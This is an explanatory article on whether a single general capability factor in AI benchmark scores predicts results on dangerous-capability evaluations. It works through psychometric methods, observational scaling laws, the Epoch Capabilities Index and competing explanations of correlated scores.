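# Does One General Capability Factor Predict How AI Models Perform on Dangerous-Capability Tasks?

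## What does it mean for one factor to predict dangerous capability?

The general capability factor is a statistical summary of how well an AI model performs across many tests. Models that score highly on one test tend to score highly on most others, and the factor is the single latent quantity (inferred from the scores, not observed directly) that best accounts for this pattern. It matters for safety testing because hazardous skills may rise with it. If scores on ordinary tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge already predict how well a model will do on hazardous tasks in biology, chemistry or computer intrusion, separate tests of those tasks may add little. Judging whether they do requires a few ideas from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities through tests.

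The ordinary tests are benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines a benchmark as a curated selection of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of a model's performance. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level arithmetic word problems. One problem might ask how many loaves a baker sells in a day if he sells 12 in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. The model's score is the percentage of problems it answers correctly.

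A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy among the capabilities that need such tests. Some evaluations are written exams, such as WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that *FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability testing, describes as a measure of hazardous knowledge. Others are practical tasks. In a common computer security exercise, testers set up an isolated practice machine with a known flaw, hide a line of text in a protected file, and ask the model to fetch it. A model that returns the text has found and used the flaw.

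A model's hazardous-task score is its result on one such evaluation. The score measures what the model can do under test conditions. It doesn't measure whether the model would tend to do it in use, or how much harm would follow.

### The general factor in human test scores

The idea of a general factor comes from Charles Spearman's study of schoolchildren, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). It gives the correlations between pupils' standing in four school subjects and two musical measures. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

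| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. Spearman also pointed out that classics correlates most strongly with everything else, followed by French, and that this order hardly varies from row to row.

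A single common factor would produce this pattern. Each subject has a loading, which is how strongly it depends on the factor. If the subjects share nothing else, the correlation between any two equals the product of their loadings. Later analysis of Spearman's figures gives loadings of 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music. Their product is 0.62, and the correlation in the table is 0.63.

Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on one "common fundamental Function". He also estimated how much this function left unexplained. After correction for errors of observation, mathematics correlated with general intelligence at 0.86. Squaring that gives 0.74, so the general factor accounted for 74% of the variation in mathematics and something specific to mathematics for the other 26%. Individual pupils could still be far from the pattern. Spearman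 described the best musician in the school as "far from standing high intellectually". He saw no contradiction in this, because a correlation measures a tendency and implies a certain rate of exceptions. His samples were very small, and psychologists have argued ever since over whether the factor is one ability, but the arithmetic is the same whether or not it is.

The same approach applies to AI models, with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation among models. It treats the first of these sums as the general factor. Estimates of the factor's share of the variation range from about two thirds to 90%, depending on the models and benchmarks. But models differ from pupils in ways that affect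 these estimates. Developers design each model to improve on its predecessors, so later models tend to do better on every benchmark, and this alone raises the correlations between benchmarks. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and laboratories optimise them with known benchmarks in mind.

### The score equation

For a hazardous task, the one-factor account amounts to this equation:

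hazardous-task score = intercept + loading × general capability + domain-specific skill + measurement error

The intercept is the expected score of a model with average general capability. It depends on how hard the test is and on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. The loading is the expected rise in the hazardous-task score for each one-unit increase in general capability. When the score and general capability are both in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread around an average), the loading in this equation equals their correlation. Kearns writes the same relation for many tests and several factors as x = Lf + e, where x holds the scores, L the loadings, f the factors and e the error.

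The domain-specific term covers only how far a model's biological knowledge departs from what its general capability predicts. Knowledge that grows in step with general capability belongs to the loading term. A model with a domain-specific skill of zero can therefore still be extremely capable at hazardous biology, if that is what its general level predicts.

The residual is the gap between a model's actual hazardous-task score and the score its general capability predicts. Across a group of models, the variance explained is the share of variation in hazardous-task scores that general capability accounts for, and equals the square of the correlation between the two. The rest is residual variance, which comes from both domain-specific skill and noise.

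A test's reliability shows how much of the variation in its scores is noise. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* defines it as the fraction of a test's variance that is true-score variance, where the true score is the average over endless repetitions of the test. In the chapter's example, students flip a coin before giving their age and add or subtract a year depending on the result. Every answer is wrong by a year, but the average of ten answers is close to the real age. The chapter also warns that testers cannot tell specific skill from random error unless they give the test at least twice.

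Incremental validity is how much a test improves a prediction beyond what another measure already gives. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) traces the concept to Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a test for practical use must do better than the information people already collect routinely. The hazardous-task score is the outcome in the equation above, but for incremental validity it is one of the predictors, and the outcome is something outside the tests.

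### What a correlation of 0.87 leaves open

Suppose that hazardous-task scores correlate with general capability at 0.87 across a group of models. The square of 0.87 is about 0.76, so general capability explains 76% of the variance in those scores and leaves 24% unexplained. Variance is in squared units, so the typical prediction error is the square root of 0.24, or about half a standard deviation. Guessing the group average for every model would give a typical error of one standard deviation, so explaining 76% of the variance only halves the error.

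This margin is wide in percentage points. If the average hazardous-task score is 50% and the standard deviation is 20 points, a model one standard deviation above average in general capability has a predicted score of about 67%, with a typical error of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of such models will score between about 48% and 87%. Suppose a developer applies extra safeguards to any model that scores above 75%. The predicted score is below that threshold, but a little over one in five such models would score above it. Even a very high correlation across a group of models can therefore give weak assurance about a single model near a threshold.

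If the hazardous test has a reliability of 0.90, then 10 of the 24 percentage points of variance that general capability leaves unexplained are noise that no predictor could capture, and about 14 are domain-specific skill. General capability would then explain 84% of the variance that any predictor could explain.

The 14 points probably overstate domain-specific skill, because general capability is itself an estimate and its errors also end up in the residual. If that estimate has a reliability of 0.95, about 4 of the 14 points come from those errors, leaving 10 for skill. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that errors in AI testing are often systematic, since scores shift with the phrasing of questions, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. A question format that suits one model and disadvantages another will do so every time, so the test appears reliable and the shift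 is mistaken for domain-specific skill. Repeating the test will not expose this. A second test of the same domain in a different format may, because real skill in chemistry should raise a model's residual on both tests, while a format effect should not.

The correlation also depends on which models are in the group. If we apply the same test and equation to models whose general capability has half the standard deviation, the loading term contributes a quarter of its former variance while the residual variance stays the same. The correlation drops from 0.87 to 0.66 and the variance explained from 76% to 44%, although the typical error in percentage points has not changed. A correlation from a sample that runs from very weak to very strong models is therefore a poor guide to how well general capability separates the leading models.

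Finally, some correlations are rank correlations, which apply the ordinary formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores. Squaring one therefore gives the shared variance in ranks. The difference can be large. Suppose five models have general scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and hazardous-task scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50. The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation is 0.74, so a straight line based on general scores explains only 55% of the variance in hazardous-task scores. The line misses the jump at the top, which a safety tester would care about more than anything else in the data.

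### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions often conflate four claims, each of which could be true while the next is false: that benchmarks share a factor, that hazardous-task scores correlate with it, that those scores provide no information beyond it, and that evaluators can therefore drop domain-specific testing.

The evidence that benchmarks share a common factor comes from many models' scores on ordinary tests, which need not include any hazardous tasks. A strong common factor in mathematics, code and general knowledge therefore does not show how strongly a virology test would load on it.

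To show that hazardous-task scores correlate with the factor, researchers have to run hazardous tests on many of the same models and leave those tests out when they compute the factor. Otherwise, the hazardous-task scores will be partly correlated with themselves. Even a near-perfect correlation shows only how scores vary together across models, not how dangerous the models are. If better elicitation raised every model's hazardous-task score by 20 points, the intercept would change but the correlation would not.

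The claim that hazardous-task scores add nothing is about incremental validity, which is whether they improve on predictions made from general capability alone. Testing it requires an outcome other than the test scores, such as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Suppose general capability correlates with uplift at 0.60, and so explains 36% of the variation in it, and again correlates with hazardous-task scores at 0.87. If hazardous-task scores correlate with uplift at 0.52, they add nothing. If they correlate with it at 0.65, the two measures together explain 43% of the variation. The 0.87 correlation is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether hazardous-task scores add anything. Research on people gives some reason for caution about claiming that they don't. Many psychologists had concluded that tests of specific abilities add little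 to general ability in predicting performance at work. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* cites a 2017 article by Murphy that called this conclusion premature, and later work in which specific abilities added more when they matched the outcome.

Evaluators need more than statistics to decide whether to drop domain-specific testing. Hunsley and Meyer stress that they must weigh the value of a gain in prediction against the cost of the test, and that a result from one setting may not hold in another. They also relay a warning from the psychologist Anne Anastasi that even a valid test is likely to add only a little when the events being predicted are very rare. A tiny gain may not justify the expense in personnel selection, but it might when severe harm is at stake, because the harm from a single miss could far outweigh the expense of years of testing.

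The quality of the dangerous-capability tests matters too. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. A general score that analysts have checked only against those tests has the same blind spots, so a close match between the two would not reveal a capability that both had missed. The tests' weakness is therefore a poor reason to drop them and rely on the general score.

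## How many dimensions do AI benchmark scores have?

Most analyses of AI benchmark scores find one large dimension, the general factor, and a few much smaller ones. The statistical method partly determines how many of the small ones count as real. The methods are easiest to follow on a table small enough to check by hand.

### PCA, factor analysis and parallel analysis on six models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores for 77 language models, including the six below. MMLU tests general knowledge, HellaSwag tests common sense, and HumanEval tests programming. The benchmark scores are percentages, and the last two columns show the results of a PCA on these six models alone.

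| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 24 | 37 | 1 | −2.04 | −0.08 |
| Pythia-12B | 26 | 70 | 12 | −0.62 | −0.21 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 39 | 49 | 12 | −0.89 | −0.20 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31 | 61 | 34 | −0.12 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-70B | 70 | 87 | 30 | 1.78 | −0.85 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 60 | 78 | 55 | 1.90 | 0.60 |

The first step is to put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation. CodeLlama-70B is then 0.96 standard deviations above average on MMLU, 0.77 on HellaSwag and 1.58 on HumanEval. Each benchmark now has a variance of 1, so the three benchmarks have a total variance of 3.

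PCA then finds the weighted sum of the three columns that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. The best weights are 0.58 for MMLU, 0.59 for HellaSwag and 0.56 for HumanEval, so CodeLlama-70B gets 0.58 × 0.96 + 0.59 × 0.77 + 0.56 × 1.58 = 1.90. This sum, called the first component, has a variance of 2.43 across the six models, which is 81% of the total. Its weights are all positive and nearly equal, so it is close to a plain average.

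The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first. It accounts for 11% of the total variance. Its weights are 0.82 for HumanEval, −0.49 for MMLU and −0.30 for HellaSwag, so models score high on it when they program better than expected from their other scores. Only the two CodeLlama models, which had extra training on code, score above zero.

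PCA redescribes all the variation in the table, including noise and whatever is peculiar to one test, whereas factor analysis splits each test's variance into a part it shares with the other tests and a part of its own, and uses the factors to explain only the shared part. MMLU correlates with HellaSwag at 0.770 and with HumanEval at 0.675, and HellaSwag correlates with HumanEval at 0.700. If one factor accounts for these correlations, each is the product of two tests' loadings, as in Spearman's data. The square of MMLU's loading is then 0.770 × 0.675 / 0.700, which gives a loading of 0.862. The same arithmetic gives 0.894 for HellaSwag and 0.783 for HumanEval.

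The average of the squared loadings is 72%, so the general factor explains 72% of the variance across the same six models, compared with 81% for the first component. The component's share is larger because it also includes some of the variation specific to single tests. The factor reproduces all three correlations exactly, but three loadings can almost always fit three correlations, so checking whether one factor is enough requires at least four tests.

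Even random numbers have a largest component, so analysts need a standard for deciding which components to keep. Parallel analysis generates many random tables of the same size and keeps only the real components that are larger than their random counterparts. This standard is demanding with six models, because two unrelated columns of six random numbers typically correlate at about 0.45 in one direction or the other. If all three correlations were that size, the two largest components would account for 63% and 18% of the variance, or for 48% each, depending on the signs. In both cases, the real first component (81%) is larger than its random counterpart and the real second component (11%) is smaller. This rough version of the test therefore keeps only the first, even though the second matches a known difference in training. A component that fails parallel analysis may be real but too small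 to detect with the models available.

### Studies before 2025

The models in the early studies are now far behind the leading ones, but those studies produced the disagreement over whether there is one factor or several.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models of the GPT-3 generation on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language model tests. Scores on different tasks were mostly positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.56. The Hull method, which chooses the number of factors by balancing fit against simplicity, indicated three.

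With more than one factor, many different sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well. Analysts therefore rotate the factors, which means choosing the set in which each test loads mainly on one factor. Burnell and colleagues used oblimin rotation, which allows the factors to correlate. They interpreted the three factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively. The arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, for example, loaded 0.96 on reasoning and 0.04 on comprehension.

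Twenty-nine models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and the fit was poor. One standard fit index was 0.70 out of a maximum of 1, and analysts usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian factor analysis, which works better with small samples, sorted most of the tasks into similar groups. Instruction tuning also provides some evidence for separate factors. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), a trade-off that a single capability number would not show.

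David Ilić reached a different answer in the same year. According to Ruan and colleagues, he found that one factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard and GLUE. Ilić and Gilles Gignac again found a common factor across benchmarks in a 2024 paper in the journal *Intelligence*.

The pattern also appeared outside English. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) tested models on eight Danish tasks, from citizenship exam questions to news summaries, and found that the first principal component explained 75% of the variance. They also report 95% for a single underlying factor. A factor that fits the data cannot explain more of the total variance than the first component does, so the 95% is most likely a share of only the variance that the tasks have in common. Differences like this often make percentages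 from different studies impossible to compare.

Ruan and colleagues ran their PCA on the 77 models and eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families. A family is a set of models built in the same way at different sizes, such as Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. A separate analysis of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave similar components.

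### From components to observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues wanted to use the components to predict performance on other tasks. An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. This works within one model family but poorly across families, because some use compute much more efficiently than others. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the largest BLOOM model used more than four times the training compute of Llama-2-7B but scored 31% on MMLU, while Llama-2-7B scored 44%. Phi-2 used about a quarter of Llama-2-7B's compute and scored 58%.

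An observational scaling law deals with this in two equations. For a model with training compute C and component scores S:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

accuracy on a new task ≈ σ(β × S + α)

In the first equation, θ and ν differ between families, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to a family's component scores, and that amount depends on the family. On the first component, this linear relationship explained over 90% of the variance within each family. In the second equation, β and α depend on the task but are the same for every family. Forecasting a model's performance on a task therefore requires only its benchmark scores, so the method can also be used for models whose developers keep their training compute secret.

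The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It equals 2% at −4, 12% at −2, 50% at 0 and 88% at 2. A model family that improves steadily from −4 to 0 therefore gains 10 percentage points between −4 and −2, and 38 between −2 and 0. Ruan and colleagues use this to explain "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, because the steep part of a smooth curve looks like a jump when only a few models are plotted.

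Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting the curves to weaker models and predicting stronger ones. The standard split used 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B to predict the other 30. The tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks, because the prediction would otherwise have been too easy. Forecasts based on the components were much more accurate than those based on compute or model size. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the far larger Llama-3.1-405B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well, but one for arithmetic word problems with plain prompting was somewhat off.

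For agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions in sequence, Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on each of two benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. Curves fitted to the remaining models, which scored more than 10 percentage points lower, accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard. HumanEval, a programming test, had a large weight in both predictions, so programming skill mattered especially for agents. With so few models held out, this test provides little evidence about the typical error for a new model.

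These successes do not show that the general factor alone is a good predictor. Ruan and colleagues compared forecasts using one to four components, and three gave the most reliable results across all the tasks. The second and third components account for only about 17% of the variance in benchmark scores, but they improved predictions on particular tasks. They could also improve predictions on a hazardous task that draws heavily on programming. The forecasts also assume fairly simple prompting. Ruan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or heavy computation at run time, both of which testers may use to elicit dangerous capabilities.

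### Evidence from newer models

The most direct recent evidence comes from Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They ran a factor analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks, which is a much better ratio of models to tests than Burnell and colleagues had. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, and this factor explained 75% of the variance. Its loadings were:

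| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 0.861 |
| Terminal Bench | Command-line tasks | 0.834 |
| MMLU Pro | Broad knowledge | 0.825 |
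| τ-Bench | Conversational agent tasks | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.768 |

Squaring these loadings shows that the factor explains 89% of the variance for GPQA Diamond but only 59% for Humanity's Last Exam. Because even a strong single factor can explain such different shares of the variance on different tests, the average of 75% is a poor guide to how well it would predict scores on a test outside the set.

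Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes the simpler approach of comparing benchmarks two at a time, and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so subject matter makes a small difference. These figures are rough because some pairs have as few as five models in common.

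The first component is smaller in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a PCA of benchmarks created since 2023. It accounts for about half the variance, and its weights are again all positive. Parallel analysis puts a second component on the borderline of significance. This component has positive weights on agentic tasks such as operating a computer and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models, made by Anthropic, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that this fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. This second component resembles the one in the six-model table, which also failed the statistical test but matched what developers had trained their models to do.

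### The Epoch Capabilities Index and missing scores

PCA needs a complete table, and nobody tests every model on every benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, or 19% of the possible combinations. Their solution became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates general capability from whatever scores exist. Its formula is:

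score = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates models with capabilities near its difficulty. σ is the same logistic function as before, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, its expected score is σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it is σ(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%. A model with an ECI of 140 would score about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. The two models' scores therefore differ by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML.

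The same formula can also convert a benchmark score into an ECI. Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, while another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. Both scores imply an ECI of 150, so the two models can be compared even though they share no benchmark. This is possible because other models have taken both benchmarks, which fixes their relative difficulty. The procedure estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing values that bring the predicted scores close to the observed ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the original version minimised the squared gaps over the observed scores only, so missing scores had no effect and didn't need to be estimated. The current version uses Bayesian statistics and also gives a range of plausible values for each model. In practice, a model needs at least four usable scores.

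The scale is arbitrary because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index avoids guessing at missing scores by assuming that a single number describes each model, so it can't be used as evidence that capability has one dimension. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false and chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average. The errors followed a pattern across model families. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A general index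 is most likely to miss dangerous capabilities in a model of this kind.

Ho and colleagues also compared the index with an outside measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for single benchmarks was 62%. Combining many tests predicted the time horizon better than the typical single benchmark did, at least for a broad measure of software and reasoning tasks.

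### Why the studies count different numbers of factors

The factor counts conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, but their 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component of their data would account for at least about 58% of the variance. Their largest factor accounts for only 33% because rotation spread the shared variance over all three. Haznitrama and colleagues extracted a single factor, which kept all of the shared variance because there was nothing to rotate. Their figure of 75% is therefore not comparable with Burnell's 33%.

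A general factor can also underlie several correlated factors. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, and those two correlate at 0.22. One broader factor with loadings of about 1.00 on comprehension, 0.43 on language modelling and 0.51 on reasoning would reproduce these correlations, by the same arithmetic as in the six-model example. The estimates are very uncertain with 29 models, but three factors and one general factor can clearly both describe the same data.

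The choice of tests matters at least as much. A separate factor can only show up if several tests measure it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because they had four tests of pure text prediction. The other studies had no such group of tests, so they could not have found one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between Burnell and Ilić partly to test sets that do not cover the relevant abilities broadly enough. Haznitrama and colleagues show what a standard set can miss. They gave ten models a visual pattern test adapted from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic human intelligence test, and scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. Ten models is too few for a precise estimate, but 0.09 is far from the loadings in their main analysis.

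The sample of models affects the result too. Ruan and colleagues' main analysis left out instruction-tuned models, so it could not show the trade-off between reasoning and text prediction that Burnell and colleagues saw. A wide span of release dates also strengthens the first factor. Epoch AI's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Krakauer covers 39 models over the same years. Fiction.liveBench includes only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks are more likely to rank those models differently.

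Finally, researchers sometimes impute missing scores, meaning they fill them in with estimates. Ruan and colleagues used values predicted from the first component, which makes a table look more one-dimensional than it is, but they imputed less than 1% of their scores. For its PCA, Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. Such an estimate can't show that a model is unusually good or bad at a test it never took, so the smaller components may be less reliable than they look. This is a particular problem for dangerous capabilities, because if a model's score in a hazardous field were estimated, the table wouldn't show any unusual strength there.

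## Is the common factor a single ability?

A large first factor shows that models' scores rise and fall together, but it doesn't show why. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible reasons. In a "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent skills, and developers must improve each one separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all of these skills at once and the scores still rise together.

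The history of AI has examples of both worlds. AlphaGo fits the contingent world because it played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models fit the deep world because they learned only to predict the next piece of web text, yet beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

In the deep world, a model that gets better at mathematics and programming also gets better at hazardous skills such as planning a chemical synthesis, even if its developer never trained it to do so. In the contingent world, it gets better at a hazardous skill only if its training exercises that skill, and the developer could choose to leave that training out.

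Both worlds predict a positive manifold, so finding one doesn't show which world we are in. Burnham sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component of Epoch AI's data. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would make less sense if every skill came from a single ability. But training on specialised data could still improve other skills, so the spending isn't decisive evidence either.

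### Correlated scores without a common cause

Godfrey Thomson answered Spearman about human intelligence with what psychologists now call sampling theory. It holds that each test draws on many small mental processes and that any two tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 independent processes and each test uses 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 on average, so they will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Every pair of tests will correlate positively even though no single process drives them all. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, Thomson therefore argued that this pattern of positive correlations, called the positive manifold, does not require a general factor.

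Now suppose a hazardous task also uses 60 processes, but ordinary tests never use 30 of them. The task will share only about 18 processes with each ordinary test, so the correlation will be 0.3. If sampling theory is right, performance on a hazardous task correlates with general capability only to the extent that the task uses the same processes as ordinary tests.

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe another mechanism, called mutualism, in which skills help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. In their model, each skill x_i grows until it settles at:

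x_i = K_i + the sum of M_ij × x_j over all other skills j

K_i is the skill's own limit, and M_ij is how much skill j helps skill i. Two skills with independent limits will correlate at 0.55 if M is 0.3 in both directions. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply the same covariances between tests, so no analysis of test correlations could distinguish them.

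Measurements of change over time can help distinguish a single general ability from mutualism, in which separate abilities strengthen each other. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism explained these changes better than a general factor did. With AI models, researchers could also run an experiment by training a model on one skill and measuring which others improve, but a table of benchmark scores doesn't include such an experiment.

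### Release dates and model size

Unrelated skills can also correlate because both improve over time. Suppose that two skills each equal a trend that rises with release date, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The trend might have a variance of 9 among models with widely spread release dates, but only 0.25 among models released close together.

| | Wide range of dates | Narrow range of dates |
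|---|---|---|
| Variance of the trend | 9 | 0.25 |
| Total variance of each skill | 10 | 1.25 |
| Correlation between the skills | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Typical error when guessing the group average | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Typical error when predicting one skill from the other | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Typical error when predicting a skill from the trend | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.2, but the typical error in predicting one skill from the other hardly changes. The correlation is high in the first group mainly because that group mixes very old and very new models, which makes the group average a bad guess for each model. In both groups, the release date predicts each skill better than the other skill does. A general factor computed from many skills like these would reflect little more than each model's release date.

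Krakauer checked how far this explains the real factor. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores on five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's time trend, all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive across the 19 models with complete scores, averaging 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So models that score above the trend on one benchmark tend to score above it on the others too, which would not happen with the two skills in the table. This still fits the contingent world, because a developer with more money and computing power than its rivals could put more work into every skill separately.

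The common factor may also reflect model size rather than a single ability. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. Model size, measured in parameters (a model's adjustable values), explained 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best understood as a proxy for size.

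Kearns built a "structured capabilities" model to separate the two. In it, an AI model's size influences several capabilities, and benchmark scores reflect those capabilities plus some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

But the new model also relates capabilities to scores with logistic curves instead of straight lines. When Kearns kept the curves and left out size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curves, not the adjustment for size, seem to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns separately subtracted the effect of size from every subtask, and the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same size, those that do better on one subtask therefore still tend to do better on others. Kearns also reports that size explained just 25%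 of the variance in the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found.

The comparison with ordinary factor models is mixed. Adding size improved two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, but the version without size did slightly better on measures of fit alone.

Kearns then tested how well each method predicts by leaving out one subtask at a time, fitting the method to the lowest 80% of scores on that subtask and predicting the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask. The poor result for size alone is more informative, because it shows that scores on other tests contain a lot of information about a new task that size does not. This is hard to reconcile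 with the idea that the general factor is only a proxy for size.

### Looking for separate abilities

A set of tests can hide a second ability if none of them is hard enough to require it. Krakauer looked for this in data on 39 models and 14 benchmarks by calculating an effective number of dimensions:

(sum of the components' variances)² / (sum of their squared variances)

With five benchmarks, this measure equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variance and 5 if all five components account for equal shares. On four older benchmarks, it stayed at 1.1 to 1.2 throughout. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, which is harder, the measure rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer, joined the sample. Krakauer concludes that models look one-dimensional on each generation of tests until harder tests reveal new differences between them.

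This is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. Across all 19 models, Krakauer reports an effective number of 1.23, or 1.61 without the time trend, and no second component passed parallel analysis. In the newest group, the first component's share dropped to 64%, but that group has only four models.

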